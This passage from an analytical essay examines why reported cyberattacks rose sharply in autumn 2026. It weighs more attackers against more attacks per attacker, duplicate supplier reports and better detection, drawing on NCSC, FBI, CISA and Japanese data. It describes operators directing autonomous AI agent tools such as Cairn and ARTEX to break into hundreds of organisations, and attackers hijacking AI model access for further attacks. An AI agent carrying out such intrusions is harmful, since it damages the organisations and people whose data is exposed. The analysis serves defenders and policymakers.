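American agencies have published less. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) quotes the FBI's 5 December announcement that AI-enabled campaigns had been hitting critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. The FBI named no victims and gave no count. A few days earlier, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had reported "numerous" incidents. According to The Hacker News, CISA did not separate attempts from successful break-ins, and found that the AI programs changed the pace of attacks but not the technique.

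### New attackers or more attacks from each

Japan's regulator received about 670 more reports in the first 16 days of October than the 160 or so it would have received at September's daily rate. The extra reports could have come from 670 new attackers who each broke into one organisation, or from seven people who each broke into about 100.

One hacker has reportedly done the latter. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes someone who set AI agents to work on 25 September. Over the next few weeks, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and got into about 100 companies. This is the Cairn case, which Sanabria also discusses, and it supports both explanations. The operators were new attackers in the sense that matters for thresholds because they lacked skill, but there were so many victims because each operator could attack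 so many targets.

Other evidence for new attackers is less direct. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reports findings from early September by Google's threat researchers that both criminals and state-backed groups were increasingly using AI to automate their attacks and carry out more of them. This kind of reach increases the number of attacks even if there are no new attackers. A small gang with the reach of a state can attack as many organisations as a state could, but it may still be unable to break into a well-defended one.

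The NCSC's finding that the programs offer nothing new to a typical attacker does not settle the question either. The programs mainly save time for someone who already knows how to break into a badly protected website, but they make the attack possible for someone who does not. An investigator may find the same familiar weakness in both cases.

The best-documented campaigns came from groups that could already carry out attacks. The Hacker News describes two such groups with links to China. Storm-0940 used ARTEX in an attack that began with the software company ConnectWise, and its agents tried to sign in to the cloud accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases the group went from first contact to privileged access in under three hours. Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine. Sabin reports that the attempts took 11 days. AI adds more to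 such a group's labour than to its skill. It would have done the same for the two men behind the Uber breach, who had a large number of unused passwords.

Amazon found that hackers used ARTEX to steal access to AI models and then used the stolen computing power to run further attacks, Sabin reports. Cost hardly limits how many attacks those hackers can run, so the total can grow quickly even if no one else becomes able to carry them out.

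A few large campaigns could also produce a sudden rise in reports without a rise in attacks. Many companies hand customer data to the same suppliers, and Japan's regulator notes that a supplier and its client may both report the same event. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a survey by MM Research Institute, which until the summer had found fewer than ten breaches a month at providers of cloud services to businesses. In November it found 52, out of 237 breaches of all kinds. One of them, at the data company Plaid on 13 November, affected about 2,200 client companies. If a third of those clients filed their own reports, that attack would add more than 700 to the regulator's count.

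A different Japanese count more than doubled, rather than rising fivefold. Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026) gives 193 incidents for October, up 138 per cent on September, which implies about 80 in September. This difference between the counts would be expected if many October reports concerned the same few suppliers, but the two counts may simply cover different companies.

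An attack of this type doesn't require AI. Sabin reports that in November an unknown group infected about 178 major websites in less than a day through one service that all the sites used, and that there was no sign at that point that the group had used AI.

Better detection probably accounts for some of the rise as well. Autonomous attack programs are noisy, so defenders notice them more easily than careful human intruders. The Japanese totals include suspected leaks, and the share of reports in which the company did not yet know how many people were affected rose from 3 per cent in April to 24 per cent in October. The regulator took all these figures from companies' first reports, so the change isn't just due to recent cases still being under investigation. Companies may have begun to report suspected leaks after seeing other companies in the news. They may also have faced faster attacks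 that left them less time to find out how many people were affected.

Detection is unlikely to explain the whole increase in reports, because investigators have directly observed campaigns on a scale that few human teams could match. But no single cause has to be large, because their effects multiply. If the number of attackers, the number of attacks per attacker, the share of attacks that victims notice and the number of reports per breach each rose by half, there would be about five times as many reports.

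### Models, tools and dates

The order of events is some help in separating these causes.

| Date in 2026 | Tools | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before June | Cairn and PentAGI, a similar program, already in use | |
| July | Release of ARTEX | 212 reports in Japan |
| August | Fewer than ten new ARTEX consoles a week | First known malicious use of ARTEX; Cairn operations begin |
| September | | Start of the NCSC's "marked rise"; 303 reports in Japan |
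| October | Developer withdraws ARTEX; 900 or more new consoles a week | 830 reports in Japan by the 16th |
| November | English version passes 6,900 copies | Breach at Plaid |

The Hacker News reported in September 2025, a year before the rise, that attackers were using a free program of this type called HexStrike, so these programs alone can't explain the timing. Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Forlini that autonomous attacks were becoming more common mainly because the models had become much better at coding and using other software over the past year or so. A program that directs AI agents is only as useful as the agents, so the same program could have been nearly worthless with the models of 2025.

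Linking the rise to any particular model is harder. The Cairn hacker used a mixture of DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's Claude Code. A capable open model was also available well before October. When an AI agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, the company used the open model GLM 5.2 to help fend it off. New models now arrive so often that almost any increase in crime will begin within weeks of a release, so the timing is weak evidence that the release caused the increase.

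The dates of the attacks are uncertain too. The Japanese table records when reports arrived, and an intruder may have been inside a system for weeks by then. Official assessments also lag. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), published on 3 November, notes that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said a marked rise in attacks had begun in September. These statements can both be true because the attackers were mostly exploiting old weaknesses, but a government that watched only the new flaws would have missed the start of the rise.

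Some of the effect of recent AI progress may still be to come, because most of the attacks on record could have been carried out with models much weaker than the best available. In December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that the progress of frontier models was changing the risk for every organisation.

### What each view would have predicted

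Nobody seems to have published a forecast for autumn 2026 based on any of the three views, so the comparison depends on what their premises imply.

If the risk were rising gradually, attacks should have increased over several generations of models, with fairly skilled newcomers appearing first. Japan's figures fit that pattern from April to September, but not in the first half of October. People who expected a gradual rise can reply that attackers' thresholds were still widely spread, and that a shared program broke the assumption that attackers act independently. This is a reasonable defence of the claim about thresholds, but it means that total risk can rise suddenly whenever somebody publishes a good enough tool, which is normal in hacking.

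If AI replaces skill, many unskilled attackers should appear quickly in unconnected places. The Cairn operators are the kind of attackers we would then expect, and their victims were companies that had made basic security mistakes. AI may therefore have already replaced skill for the easiest attacks, while break-ins at better-defended organisations still depend on the operator's skill. But a few documented novices do not show that there were many, and skilled groups ran the largest known campaigns.

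The view that willingness and persistence matter more implies that people who were already attacking would attack more, using familiar methods on easy targets. The NCSC and CISA findings fit this best. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) also expects, in its annual review, that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups without fundamentally changing their goals. At least in its reassuring form, however, the view underestimates the size of the effect, because risk can grow even with a fixed number of willing attackers if each of them can attack a thousand targets in a month.

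The best-supported explanation of the rise is that existing attackers launched more attacks, though some unskilled newcomers clearly took part. The three views differ about the attackers, but the agencies either counted incidents or gave no count, so the newcomers' share is unknown.

Investigators could learn more by grouping incidents by operator. For each operator, they would record when the attacks began, how many organisations were hit, and whether the operator had a history of hacking before AI. Counting a breach at a supplier as one event would avoid counting it again each time a client reports it. Decoy systems record every attempt against them, so they would help to correct for changes in detection if their owners kept them the same from month to month.

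Copying would still be hard to distinguish from a common shift, but data on which models operators use could help. If the number of operators using models from before September keeps rising through 2027, new capability can't be the reason, and the growth would have to come from copying, publicity or better attack programs. If nearly all the growth comes from people who start with newer models, falling thresholds are the more likely cause.
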